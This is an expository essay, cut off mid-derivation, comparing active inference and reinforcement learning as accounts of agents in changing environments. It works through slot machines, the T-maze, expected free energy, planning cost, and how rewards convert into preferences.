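# Active inference and reinforcement learning as accounts of agents in changing environments

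## Agents, rewards and beliefs in a changing environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) and active inference are two mathematical theories of how an agent, such as a robot, program, animal or person, decides what to do. In RL, the agent learns from experience which actions bring the most total reward. In active inference, it holds a probabilistic model of the world, and it perceives, learns and acts to keep its observations close to what it expects under that model. RL developed in psychology, operations research and computer science from the 1950s onward, and active inference developed in neuroscience in the 2000s. Researchers in both fields want their agents to cope with non-stationary environments, in which rewards, dynamics or goals change while the agent is acting.

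Choosing between two slot machines illustrates most of the difficulty of acting in a changing environment. Machine A pays on 80% of pulls and machine B on 20%. At some point the two payout rates swap without warning, and the player sees only wins and losses. A loss on A might be the first sign of the swap, or it might be ordinary bad luck, since A loses one pull in five even while it is the better machine. Leaving A after every loss wastes pulls on B while A is still better, but waiting for certainty means continuing to play A after it has become the worse machine.

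### Rewards and values

RL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever came earlier. A policy is a mapping from each state to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

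G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting pushes an agent towards the quicker route. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

The value of a state under a policy is the agent's average return if it starts there and follows the policy. Value is recursive because the return from any step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman and colleagues used this recursion to build dynamic programming, which finds the best policy when the transition probabilities and rewards are known. RL is for agents that lack this knowledge. In the field's standard textbook (first edition 1998), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define it as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward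 signal.

An agent can do this with or without a model of its environment. A model-free agent stores values and corrects them after each outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to describe conditioning, is about the simplest version. It moves the estimate for the chosen option a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. With a fraction of 0.1, one loss on machine A lowers its estimate from 0.80 to 0.72 and leaves the estimate for B unchanged. A model-based agent learns the transition probabilities and rewards, and plans with them.

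An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. The slot-machine player cannot see the one fact that matters, which machine is currently good. A player who models the game as an MDP with a single state, "standing in front of two machines", leaves out that fact and so models a different game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a state description must contain whatever the agent needs to predict the future.

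In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965, a hidden state s produces an observation o with probability P(o | s), and the agent sees only o. The agent therefore acts on a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state based on everything the agent has seen and done. The belief state contains all the information about the past that the best policy needs. For problems of realistic size, nobody can compute exact beliefs and the best policy for them, so practical systems approximate both.

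### Beliefs and free energy

Active inference is built around hidden states. The agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how these states change and produce observations. At a single moment, the model consists of a prior P(s), the probability of each hidden state before the observation, and a likelihood P(o | s), the probability of the observation given each hidden state. Their product is the joint probability P(o, s), from which Bayes' rule gives the posterior P(s | o), the probability of each hidden state after the observation.

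Suppose the slot-machine player knows the payout rates, knows that the machines swap on one pull in ten on average, and was certain a moment ago that A was the good one. The prior is then 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The player pulls A and loses. The probability of a loss was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the posterior for A is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The same loss raises the probability that B is the good machine from 0.10 to 0.31, even though the player did not pull B. The Rescorla–Wagner learner cannot update its estimate for B from a pull of A, because its two estimates are not connected.

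In this literature, surprise is the negative log probability of what the agent observed, −log P(o). Here it is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Calculating it requires a sum over every hidden state, which is easy with two states but soon becomes hard as the number grows. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown parameters, each with ten possible values. The sum then has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe.

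The way round this is to work with an approximate belief Q(s) and a quantity that the agent can calculate. For any Q:

−log P(o) = −log Σₛ P(o, s)

= −log Σₛ Q(s) · [P(o, s) / Q(s)]

≤ −Σₛ Q(s) · log [P(o, s) / Q(s)] = F

The second line multiplies and divides by Q(s). The third uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. F, the variational free energy, is therefore an upper bound on surprise. The name comes from statistical physics, but F measures information and has no direct connection with heat or work.

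Two rearrangements show what lowering F does. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are identical. Splitting P(o, s) into P(s | o) · P(o) gives

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

so the gap between free energy and surprise is exactly the distance between the agent's belief and the true posterior. An agent that lowers F by adjusting Q is doing approximate Bayesian inference. Splitting P(o, s) into P(o | s) · P(s) gives

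F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σₛ Q(s) · log P(o | s)

The KL term is complexity, meaning how far the agent has moved from its prior. The sum is accuracy, meaning how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and the slot machines show the trade. After the loss on A, the player could stay put, update by Bayes' rule, or leap to the conclusion that the machines have swapped:

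| Belief that A is still good | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no update) | 0 | −1.471 | 1.471 |
| 0.69 (Bayes' rule) | 0.164 | −1.183 | 1.347 |
| 0.20 (leap) | 1.363 | −0.500 | 1.863 |

Leaping to a new belief after one loss explains that loss best but gives the highest free energy, because one loss does not justify so large a change in belief. The Bayesian update reduces free energy to the surprise, the lowest value any belief can give.

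This theory of perception extends to action because an agent can also lower free energy by changing what it observes. The neuroscientist Karl Friston combined perception and action in the free energy principle, which he developed from the mid-2000s. It starts from the premise that a living thing persists only while it stays within a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water, and that staying there amounts to keeping average surprise low.

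Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) used this to challenge RL directly in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, where they solved an RL benchmark problem without a reward signal. In the mountain-car problem, a car must park high on a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. They built a training environment whose forces carried the car to the goal, and let the agent sense 16 such trials with its own actions switched off. Then they put it in the ordinary landscape with its actions switched on. The agent expected to move as it had in training, acted to fulfil that expectation, and reached the goal, even after an unexpected push.

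The researchers still supplied the goal, though, by tuning the training environment until the car ended up where they wanted it. They also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion and switched learning off during the test. The demonstration therefore shows that the agent can resist a disturbance, but not how such an agent revises its model when the world changes permanently. Later versions of active inference are quite different. They usually work in discrete steps, score whole plans by an expected free energy, and write goals as prior preferences over observations.

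### Kinds of change

In the slot-machine game, only the rewards change. If a robot's wheel wears down, the dynamics change, since the same motor command now moves it less far. Its destination is just as valuable, but its predictions about how to get there are wrong. A delivery driver whose employer starts caring about fuel instead of speed has the opposite problem, because the map is still right but the old ranking of routes is wrong. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also includes cases such as a sensor that starts reporting differently and a control whose buttons acquire new meanings.

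*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines two common patterns of change over time. In piecewise change, the rules stay fixed between switch times and are replaced at each switch. In gradual (Lipschitz) change, the rules can shift over any interval by at most a constant times its length. An agent should drop old evidence quickly after an abrupt switch, but under slow drift it should keep a running average that favours recent evidence. If old conditions return, as rush hour does for a taxi driver, an agent that has discarded its knowledge of them has to relearn it.

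Changes also differ in how visible they are, since someone may announce the swap or the agent may have to infer it from its losses. Run and Ding propose labelling every test by what changes, how it unfolds and how far the agent can see it, which makes the slot-machine game "reward/abrupt/partial". The labels are useful because responding well to an announced switch doesn't show that an agent can detect one itself. Khetarpal and colleagues also consider what causes the change. A driver's choices affect how rival drivers behave, for example, but not the weather.

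Learning in a changing environment requires some regularity in how it changes. If the rules can change in any way at any moment, past experience carries no information about the future and no learning method can help.

### A switching world as a fixed problem

Machine A's payout rate changes over time, so a player who tracks only that rate faces a non-stationary problem. Yet one unchanging description covers the whole game. There are two hidden states, "A is good" and "B is good". On each pull the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and flips with probability 0.1, and the payouts depend on it in a fixed way. These rules are the same on the first pull and the thousandth. The game is a stationary POMDP with a hidden context, a context being a hidden state that says which set of rules is in force. ("Stationary" has its RL meaning here, that the environment's rules are fixed. As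 *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) explains, statisticians who study time series use the word for data whose distribution does not shift.)

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the general case. Their example is a lift system with a morning-rush mode, an evening-rush mode and a quiet mode. Each mode is an ordinary MDP, and the system switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. Treating each pair of a mode m and a visible state s as a hidden state gives a POMDP. The probability of going from (m, s) to (n, s′) is the probability that mode m is followed by mode n, multiplied by the probability that the action leads from s to s′ under mode m.

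The structure also reduces the number of parameters. With M modes, N states and K actions, the mode-based model has N²MK + M² parameters and the equivalent general POMDP has M²N²K. Choi and colleagues tested both on a simulated road where two streams of cars share one lane. The task had 8 states, 3 traffic modes and 2 actions, so the mode-based model had 393 parameters and the general POMDP had 1,152. Given enough data, the mode-based learner recovered the environment more accurately and much faster, but with little data both did poorly.

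The reformulation also applies beyond environments that switch between modes. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP whose transitions or rewards vary with time becomes a stationary POMDP if the hidden state includes time. In the general case this is only a formal change, because an agent that never meets the same moment twice gains nothing from knowing that each moment has fixed rules. The reformulation is useful when there are few contexts and each persists for a while, or when contexts recur.

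A standard MDP assumes a fixed world, but this separates RL from active inference much less than is often suggested. An RL agent that includes the context in its hidden state can keep a single policy, from beliefs to actions, and behave differently whenever its beliefs change. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, attribute their agents' suitability for non-stationary settings to an ability to model uncertainty over contexts, and a belief-based RL agent with the same generative model has that ability too. Both agents can also fail in the same way. If the casino one day sets both machines to pay 5%, an agent that knows only "A is good" and "B is good" will keep dividing its belief between two wrong answers.

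### Which reinforcement learning?

RL is a broad family of methods, so how it compares with active inference depends on which method is tested. Sajid and colleagues compared three agents on FrozenLake, a small grid game. One used active inference. Another used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each action in each state. The third used Bayesian RL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and acts on it. When the researchers removed the reward signal, the active inference agent kept seeking information and the Q-learning agent did not. The Bayesian RL agent behaved much like the active inference agent. A comparison with Q-learning alone would have wrongly suggested that this behavior distinguishes active inference from all RL methods.

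The choice of RL model also affects studies of people. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, a brain-imaging study, uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule as its RL model, but notes that more sophisticated model-based versions also infer the current state and how uncertain it is. If active inference fit the data better than Rescorla–Wagner, those versions would still be untested.

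The word "policy" means different things in RL and active inference. In RL, a policy maps states to actions, whereas Sajid and colleagues define a policy in active inference as a particular sequence of actions, closer to what most people would call a plan. The two definitions coincide only when the sequence is one step long.

De Vries, who argues for active inference as a basis for robots, grants that Bayesian RL and POMDP methods represent uncertainty and that RL agents can explore. The remaining difference, on this account, is that RL designers often add these abilities as extra components, whereas active inference uses a single objective for both seeking information and pursuing goals. This claim is much narrower than the claim that RL cannot handle a changing world, and harder to test.

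## How each agent scores its possible actions

Active inference scores each plan by a single objective, its expected free energy, whereas RL ranks actions by expected return alone. Researchers often test active inference on the T-maze, and one version of it is small enough to work through by hand for both agents.

A rat stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds food and the other gives a mild shock, and each arm is equally likely to hold the food. A cue in the stem of the T points to the food nine times out of ten. The rat has two moves and can enter only one arm. It can enter an arm at once and do nothing on the second move, or read the cue first and then enter an arm. Food is worth +2, a shock −2, and everything else 0. These numbers are rewards for the RL agent and log preferences, in nats, for the active inference agent, which therefore prefers food to a neutral observation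 by a factor of e², about 7.4.

### Scoring by expected return

An RL agent can give each action a in each state s a value Q(s, a), the return it expects if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting from the last move and working backwards.

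Suppose the cue points left. By Bayes' rule, the food is on the left with probability 0.9, so entering the left arm is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 and entering the right arm is worth −1.6. The best action is therefore worth 1.6, and by symmetry the same is true if the cue points right. Reading the cue gives no reward, but it always leads to a situation worth 1.6, so without discounting it is worth 1.6 too. Entering an arm without reading the cue is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The RL agent therefore reads the cue, although its objective has no term for information. The cue is valuable because it changes what the agent does next.

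An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn the values by trial and error. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in 1992, changes one value after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards a target, where α is the learning rate. The target here is the reward just received plus the best value available from the next state. Suppose every value starts at 0 and α is 0.1. On the first trial the rat reads the cue, which points left, goes left and finds food. The value of "go left when the cue points left" rises to 0.2, but the value of reading the cue stays at 0, because every option that followed it was still valued at 0 when the rat read it. The next time the cue points left, the value of reading it rises to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Over many trials the estimates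 approach 1.6, provided that the rat keeps trying every option and the learning rate falls gradually. The planner can calculate 1.6 before its first trial, but only if its model is right.

### Scoring by expected free energy

The active inference agent begins with its belief Q(s) about the hidden state, here which arm holds the food. The belief is 0.5 for each arm at the junction, and 0.9 for the indicated arm after the rat reads the cue. For each plan π, it then uses its model to predict the hidden states Q(s | π) and the observations Q(o | π) that would follow. It compares the predictions with C(o), the probability distribution that expresses its prior preferences. Finally, it converts the score G of each plan into a probability of choosing that plan:

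P(π) = exp(−βG(π)) / Σ exp(−βG(π′))

This function is a softmax, and β is the precision. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the plan with the lowest G more often.

G has two standard forms. In the first, a plan scores well if it leads to preferred observations or changes the agent's beliefs. Write E for the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under the plan, and leave out π for brevity:

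G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s)]

The first average is the expected log preference, which plays the part of reward. The second is the information gain, the expected distance between the belief after an observation and the belief before it. Bayes' rule says that Q(s | o) / Q(s) equals P(o | s) / Q(o), and substituting this gives the second form:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[ln P(o | s) − ln Q(o)]

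= E[ln Q(o) − ln C(o)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

= risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence from the predicted observations to the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation when the hidden state is known, for example when a cue sometimes points the wrong way. If the agent is unsure of its model's parameters, a further term, novelty, favours observations that would reduce this uncertainty.

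In the T-maze there are five possible observations: food, shock, cue pointing left, cue pointing right, and nothing. Their preferences must add up to 1, which subtracts the same constant, 2.354, from each log preference. The scores for single moves are:

| Move | Expected log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm without the cue | −2.354 | 0.693 | 1.661 | 0 | 1.661 |
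| Idle | −2.354 | 0 | 2.354 | 0 | 2.354 |
| Read the cue | −2.354 | 0.368 | 1.661 | 0.325 | 1.986 |
| Enter the arm the cue indicated | −0.754 | 0.325 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.429 |

Both forms give the same G in every row. Guessing and then idling totals 4.014, and reading the cue and then following it totals 2.414. The difference of 1.6 comes entirely from reward, because the two courses yield the same information. The agent starts with 0.69 nats of uncertainty about where the food is. A guess removes all of it at once, since either food or a shock reveals the location. Reading the cue removes 0.37 nats, and following it removes the remaining 0.33. With a precision of 1, the agent would choose the cue 71% of the time and each arm 14%. With a precision of 4, it would choose the cue more than 99% of the time.

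### Fixed plans and plans that react

The total of 2.414 assumes that the rat will go wherever the cue points, but a fixed sequence of actions cannot make it do so. "Read the cue, then go left" sends the rat left whatever the cue shows, so it finds food half the time and its expected reward is 0. The same is true of "read the cue, then go right". A planner using fixed sequences averages over what might happen and then chooses once, whereas the backward calculation chooses separately after each possible observation and then averages, which gives the 1.6.

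*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) reports that most active inference agents at the time scored fixed sequences of actions. Such an agent may still read the cue. The usual formula scores each step of a plan while ignoring what the agent would have observed earlier in the plan. It therefore gives "read the cue, then go left" a total of 1.986 + 1.661 = 3.647, which is lower, and so better, than the 4.014 for guessing. The difference of 0.37 arises because the formula counts the cue's information twice, once at the cue and again in the arm. Without the double counting, the two plans tie. Once the rat has read the cue, though, it can plan again from its new belief, and it then picks the correct arm.

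Replanning can make up for a fixed plan only if the agent reaches the cue. An agent that scores fixed plans this way would accept a penalty of at most 0.37 nats to read the cue, although reading it is actually worth 1.6 nats. Friston and colleagues simulated a similar problem in which a 95% reliable cue was mildly unpleasant. A rat that looked only one move ahead stayed at the junction, avoiding every shock but never finding food. A rat that looked two moves ahead read the cue and then found the food.

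Their remedy, sophisticated inference, is a recursive search over actions and the beliefs that would follow from them. If b is the current belief, u an action and g(b, u) the expected free energy of that single move, then

G(b, u) = g(b, u) + Σ Q(o′ | b, u) Σ Q(u′ | b′) G(b′, u′)

For each observation o′ that might follow, the agent works out its updated belief b′, scores the actions u′ it could take from there, and weights each score by how likely it would be to choose that action. This has almost the same structure as the Bellman equation, except that beliefs replace states, a softmax average replaces the maximum, and the score of each move includes information gain. As precision grows, the softmax average becomes a maximum. Friston and colleagues note that in this limit their scheme recovers Bayes-adaptive RL, which plans over beliefs, with expected free energy in place of an arbitrary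 reward.

An RL agent that plans over its beliefs values the cue at 1.6 and solves the cue problem without difficulty. The problem has been described as designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, on the grounds that every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this is true only of sequences fixed in advance.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, compared an agent that plans a fixed sequence of actions with one that uses sophisticated inference, which plans how to react to later observations. In a T-maze with a perfectly reliable cue, both agents found the reward in all 200 episodes, the fixed-plan agent by replanning. The researchers then built a "Reactivity Maze" with five ordinary locations, one of which was the goal, and a cue that revealed which one. Leaving the cue moved the agent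 to a random location, so the correct next move depended on where it landed. The reward was 1 for the goal, −1 for a wrong location and 0.33 for a safe exit. The fixed-plan agent read the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the goal in 61%. The agent using sophisticated inference read the cue every time and reached the goal in 94% of episodes.

### Information with no use

In the T-maze both agents make the same choice, because the information is relevant to the reward. Their choices can differ if the maze also contains a closed box with a coin inside, equally likely to show heads or tails and connected to nothing else in the maze. Opening the box takes one move. For the RL agent, no later decision depends on the coin, so opening the box is worth 0, the same as idling. If the coin is one of the hidden states in the active inference agent's model, that agent values opening the box at ln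 2, or 0.69 nats, and would accept outcomes up to 0.69 nats less preferred in order to look.

The active inference agent can even prefer the coin to the cue. Opening the box and then guessing an arm yields no reward on average but 1.39 nats of information. Reading the cue and following it yields 0.69 nats of information plus an expected reward of 4p − 2, where p is the cue's reliability. At 90% reliability, the cue scores 2.29 and the coin 1.39, but below about 67% the agent prefers the coin. With a 65% reliable cue, for instance, it gives up an expected reward of 0.6 for information that will never be useful.

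Friston and colleagues present this as an advantage, since expected free energy leads an agent to seek information its task doesn't require. Whether it helps depends on whether facts that look irrelevant turn out to matter later, and on the scale of the preferences. If food and shock were worth ±20 instead of ±2, the coin would hardly ever affect the choice.

### The cost of planning

A planner that lists every sequence of actions soon has too many to score. With 4 actions and 15 steps, there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, sequences. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On efficient computation in active inference*, count 35 trillion for 8 actions over the same 15 steps. The recursive search needs even more computation because it branches on what the agent might encounter as well as on its actions. With 100 hidden states, they estimate that it needs about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations.

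One remedy is to search only part of the tree. Friston and colleagues drop any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below 1/16. Paul and colleagues point out that an excellent outcome may lie beyond an unpromising step. Looking too few steps ahead causes a similar failure. In an 8 × 8 maze, Friston's simulated rat had to move away from its target to get round a row of locations that gave shocks. It got stuck behind the barrier when it planned one or three moves ahead, but took the shortest path when it planned four ahead. Monte Carlo tree search allocates computation more flexibly, dividing it between sequences that already look good and sequences it has rarely tried. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) adapts tree search to problems with many hidden states.

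Paul and colleagues avoid the tree by using dynamic programming, which starts from the last step and works backwards, storing a score for each action in each situation so that no calculation is repeated. With 100 states, 4 actions and 15 steps, this means storing 6,000 scores instead of evaluating a billion plans. The saving comes from organising the table by states and observations instead of by beliefs, which are far more numerous. This is a limitation when the agent has to remember something. If a long corridor separated the cue from the arms, the rat would see the same corridor wherever the cue had pointed, and a table with one entry for "corridor" could not store different scores for the two cue directions.

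RL uses the same backward recursion, and the number of beliefs to evaluate grows just as rapidly. It usually handles long horizons by learning a value function that estimates the reward expected beyond the depth of the search. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), which covers deep-learning versions of active inference, describes combining a recursive expected free energy with learned values and policies in the same way.

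A third approach, message passing, treats planning as inference. It splits the agent's joint belief about future states, observations and actions into a chain of local factors, with one set for each time step, and passes summaries between neighbouring factors until they are consistent. Nuijten and colleagues needed 180,256 numbers to store the full joint belief for their T-maze over four steps. With the factors, the amount of storage grows in proportion to the planning horizon instead of exponentially. This let them plan 20 steps ahead in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The versions of fixed-plan active inference and sophisticated inference that they used elsewhere could not run on a problem of this size. Their agent succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. A version without the information-seeking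 terms had the same success rate and took fewer steps on average (27 against 31). The key and the door came into view as the agent moved about, so the information-seeking terms did not help.

### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

Expected free energy is appealing partly because of how it is derived. The argument is that an agent that lowers variational free energy in perception must expect to keep lowering it, and should therefore favour plans that will lead to low free energy. Because the agent does not know its future observations, it averages over the ones it predicts. If this argument yields expected free energy, curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, and modellers do not have to add it separately.

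Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out the averaging and got something else. They took the variational free energy term by term, averaged it over predicted observations, and named the result the free energy of the future (FEF). Let C(o, s) be the joint distribution that combines preferences with beliefs, C(o) · Q(s | o). Then

FEF = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln C(o, s)]

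G = E[ln Q(s) − ln C(o, s)]

FEF and G differ only in the belief they use: FEF uses the one the agent would hold after the observation, and G uses the one it holds before. Subtracting G from FEF leaves E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s)], which is the information gain, so the expected free energy G equals FEF minus the information gain. The curiosity comes from subtracting the information gain, not from minimising free energy.

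If inference is exact, Q(s | o) cancels against the same factor inside C(o, s), and FEF reduces to −E[ln C(o)], the expected log preference with its sign reversed. An agent that minimises FEF then neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake. In the T-maze it would value the cue at 1.6 and the coin at 0, exactly as the RL agent does. Minimising FEF, the direct extension of free energy into the future, is therefore ordinary reward maximisation with log preferences as the rewards. Millidge and colleagues split FEF into accuracy and complexity, find that it contains the information gain with a positive sign, and conclude that the agent would explore as little as possible, which overstates the effect.

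One proposed replacement for expected free energy is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. It keeps the information gain and becomes variational free energy once the observation arrives. With exact inference, however, it equals only the risk column of the table and leaves out ambiguity. This is a drawback if the cue in the T-maze is broken and points left or right at random. Under expected free energy, reading the cue scores no better than idling, because the ambiguity of 0.69 nats cancels the drop in risk. Under the replacement, reading it scores 0.69 nats better, so the agent would choose watching pure noise over idling.

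Defenders of expected free energy derive it from physics instead. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future state. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) likewise derives its form from a version of the free energy principle that assigns probabilities to whole paths through time. Champion, Bowman and colleagues examined the scope of such derivations in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. In the path-based argument, all the usual forms of expected free energy agree when random fluctuations are negligible, so that each observation reveals the hidden state exactly. This condition doesn't hold for a cue that is wrong one time in ten.

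Some writers define risk over hidden states and others over observations. Champion and colleagues show that the state version is only an upper bound on the observation version. The state version has a derivation but does not yield the form with information gain. The observation version does, but by their account it has no rigorous derivation. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against treating the two versions as interchangeable.

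Some preferences over observations can't even be expressed as preferences over states. Champion and colleagues give an example with two hidden states, each of which produces its own typical observation 60% of the time and the other state's observation 40% of the time. An agent might want to see the first observation 80% of the time, but no mixture of the two states produces it more than 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. Either kind of preference works in practice if the designer uses it alone, but a theory that needs both at once restricts which goals an agent can have.

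Nuijten and colleagues answer the objection about derivation by adding three "epistemic priors" to the agent's generative model and leaving the objective unchanged. The first makes a plan more probable if it keeps many future states open, the second favours states whose observations are predictable, and the third favours observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model is equivalent to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity penalty for changing beliefs. Perception and planning become one kind of calculation, which is useful because it lets message passing handle planning.

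The derivation does not explain why an agent should have the priors it assumes. Nuijten and colleagues say they chose them so that the algebra would produce expected free energy. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the posterior, which inference is supposed to produce. The agent therefore has to find beliefs that are consistent with priors computed from those same beliefs, which its optimiser managed in all three test environments. Millidge and colleagues' point still applies, because the curiosity now enters through the priors instead of through a subtraction.

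The experiments also leave open whether such priors are needed. In the T-maze, two versions of the agent without them never read the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes. The researchers conclude that an agent needs the priors to anticipate the value of information. But these agents planned actions that could depend on their location and not on what the cue had shown, so they could not plan to go where the cue pointed. An agent that can plan this has a reason to read the cue even if it seeks only reward.

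Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, found that epistemic priors alone are not enough for good planning. Ordinary inference from a goal is too optimistic. An agent that assumes it will end up rich and infers which actions probably led there will overrate buying a lottery ticket, because the assumption implies that the ticket wins. They rewrote the epistemic priors as corrections to the entropies in the free energy and added a separate correction, from earlier work on planning as inference, that stops the agent from counting on lucky outcomes. In three grid worlds, agents with both corrections outperformed agents that lacked one or both.

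## Goals as rewards and goals as expected observations

In the T-maze, the same numbers served as rewards for the RL agent and as log preferences for the active inference agent. Interpreting them in these two ways often, but not always, leads to the same behaviour.

RL rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. This signal is part of the problem the agent faces. A designer who wants a robot to tidy a room decides which events earn reward, and the robot learns whatever behaviour earns the most, even if that means pushing the mess into a cupboard.

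In active inference, a reward is one more observation, like a colour or a sound, and the preference distribution C(o) covers all of them. Sajid and colleagues conclude that an outcome's value belongs to the agent and not to the environment, so two agents in the same place can value the same outcome differently. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) include reward among the agent's observations and give the agent a distribution over the rewards it would like to see. They call this a biased model because it assigns high probability to events that are good for the agent. If the bias also affected perception, a slot-machine player who wanted to win would see wins that had not happened. Tschantz and colleagues therefore bias only the probabilities of observations and leave the inference from observations to hidden states unchanged.

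### Converting rewards into preferences

If R(o) is the reward for observation o, the matching preference distribution is

C(o) = exp(κR(o)) / Σ exp(κR(o′))

Here κ is a precision that scales the preferences. It differs from β in the previous section, which scales complete plan scores. Taking logarithms reverses the conversion:

R(o) = (1/κ) ln C(o) + constant

Suppose an agent prefers to see A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. With κ = 1, the rewards are ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for A and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for B. Adding 1.61 to both gives 1.39 and 0, which describe the same preferences, as do rewards of 0.35 and 0 with κ = 4. The preferences determine only the product of κ and the gap between the rewards.

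Sajid and colleagues tested the conversion from rewards to preferences on FrozenLake. They varied the rewards for reaching the goal, falling into the hole and standing on any other square, and gave the active inference agent preferences with the same relative weights. This agent behaved almost identically to the Bayesian RL agent, and both solved the task once the goal had a positive value. The Q-learning agent was more sensitive to the exact rewards, and took fewer steps when ordinary squares had a negative reward.

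The conversion discards the constant, which is harmless if every episode has the same length. But if an episode can end early, adding 1 to every reward gives an RL agent a reason to stay alive and collect more. The corresponding preferences do not change, because they must add up to 1. An active inference agent that can die therefore needs another way to represent how bad death is.

### Matching a distribution or maximising a reward

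Suppose one button always shows A and another always shows B, and the agent still prefers 80% A and 20% B. The active inference agent scores the first button at −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and the second at −ln 0.2 = 1.61. With a precision β of 1, the softmax makes it press the A button 80% of the time, and with a precision of 4, 99.6% of the time. A reward maximiser always presses the A button.

Here the difference comes from the softmax, and raising β removes it. Another difference remains at any β, because risk compares whole distributions. Risk equals minus the expected log preference, minus the entropy (the spread) of what the agent predicts it will see:

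| How often the agent sees A | Expected log preference | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 80% of the time | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

An agent that maximises reward chooses the top row, while one that minimises risk chooses the middle row and ranks seeing A every time and tossing a coin equally.

Suppose a third button shows A on 80% of presses and B on the rest. If the agent's model attributes the variation to a hidden state that each observation reveals, the third button has no risk or ambiguity, so it scores 0 and the agent prefers it to the A button however high β is. If the model treats the variation as noise in the observation, ambiguity adds 0.5 and the agent prefers the A button. Raising κ to 4 also makes the agent prefer the A button, because the preferred probability of A is then 99.6%. A modeller who wants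 the agent to maximise reward therefore has to raise κ as well as β.

The same is true of the T-maze with a 65% reliable cue, where the agent preferred to look at an irrelevant coin. No value of β changes that ranking. Doubling the preferences raises the score for reading and following the cue from 1.29 to 1.89, above the 1.39 for the coin, so the agent chooses the cue.

Sajid and colleagues point out that some RL algorithms are also designed to match a target distribution over states. Researchers in either field can therefore choose whether an agent's objective is to match a distribution or to maximise reward.

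### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when the two objectives agree. They began with an agent that sees the state, knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With preferences proportional to exp(κR), the expected free energy of a plan is

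G = −κ · (expected total reward) − (entropy of future states) + constant

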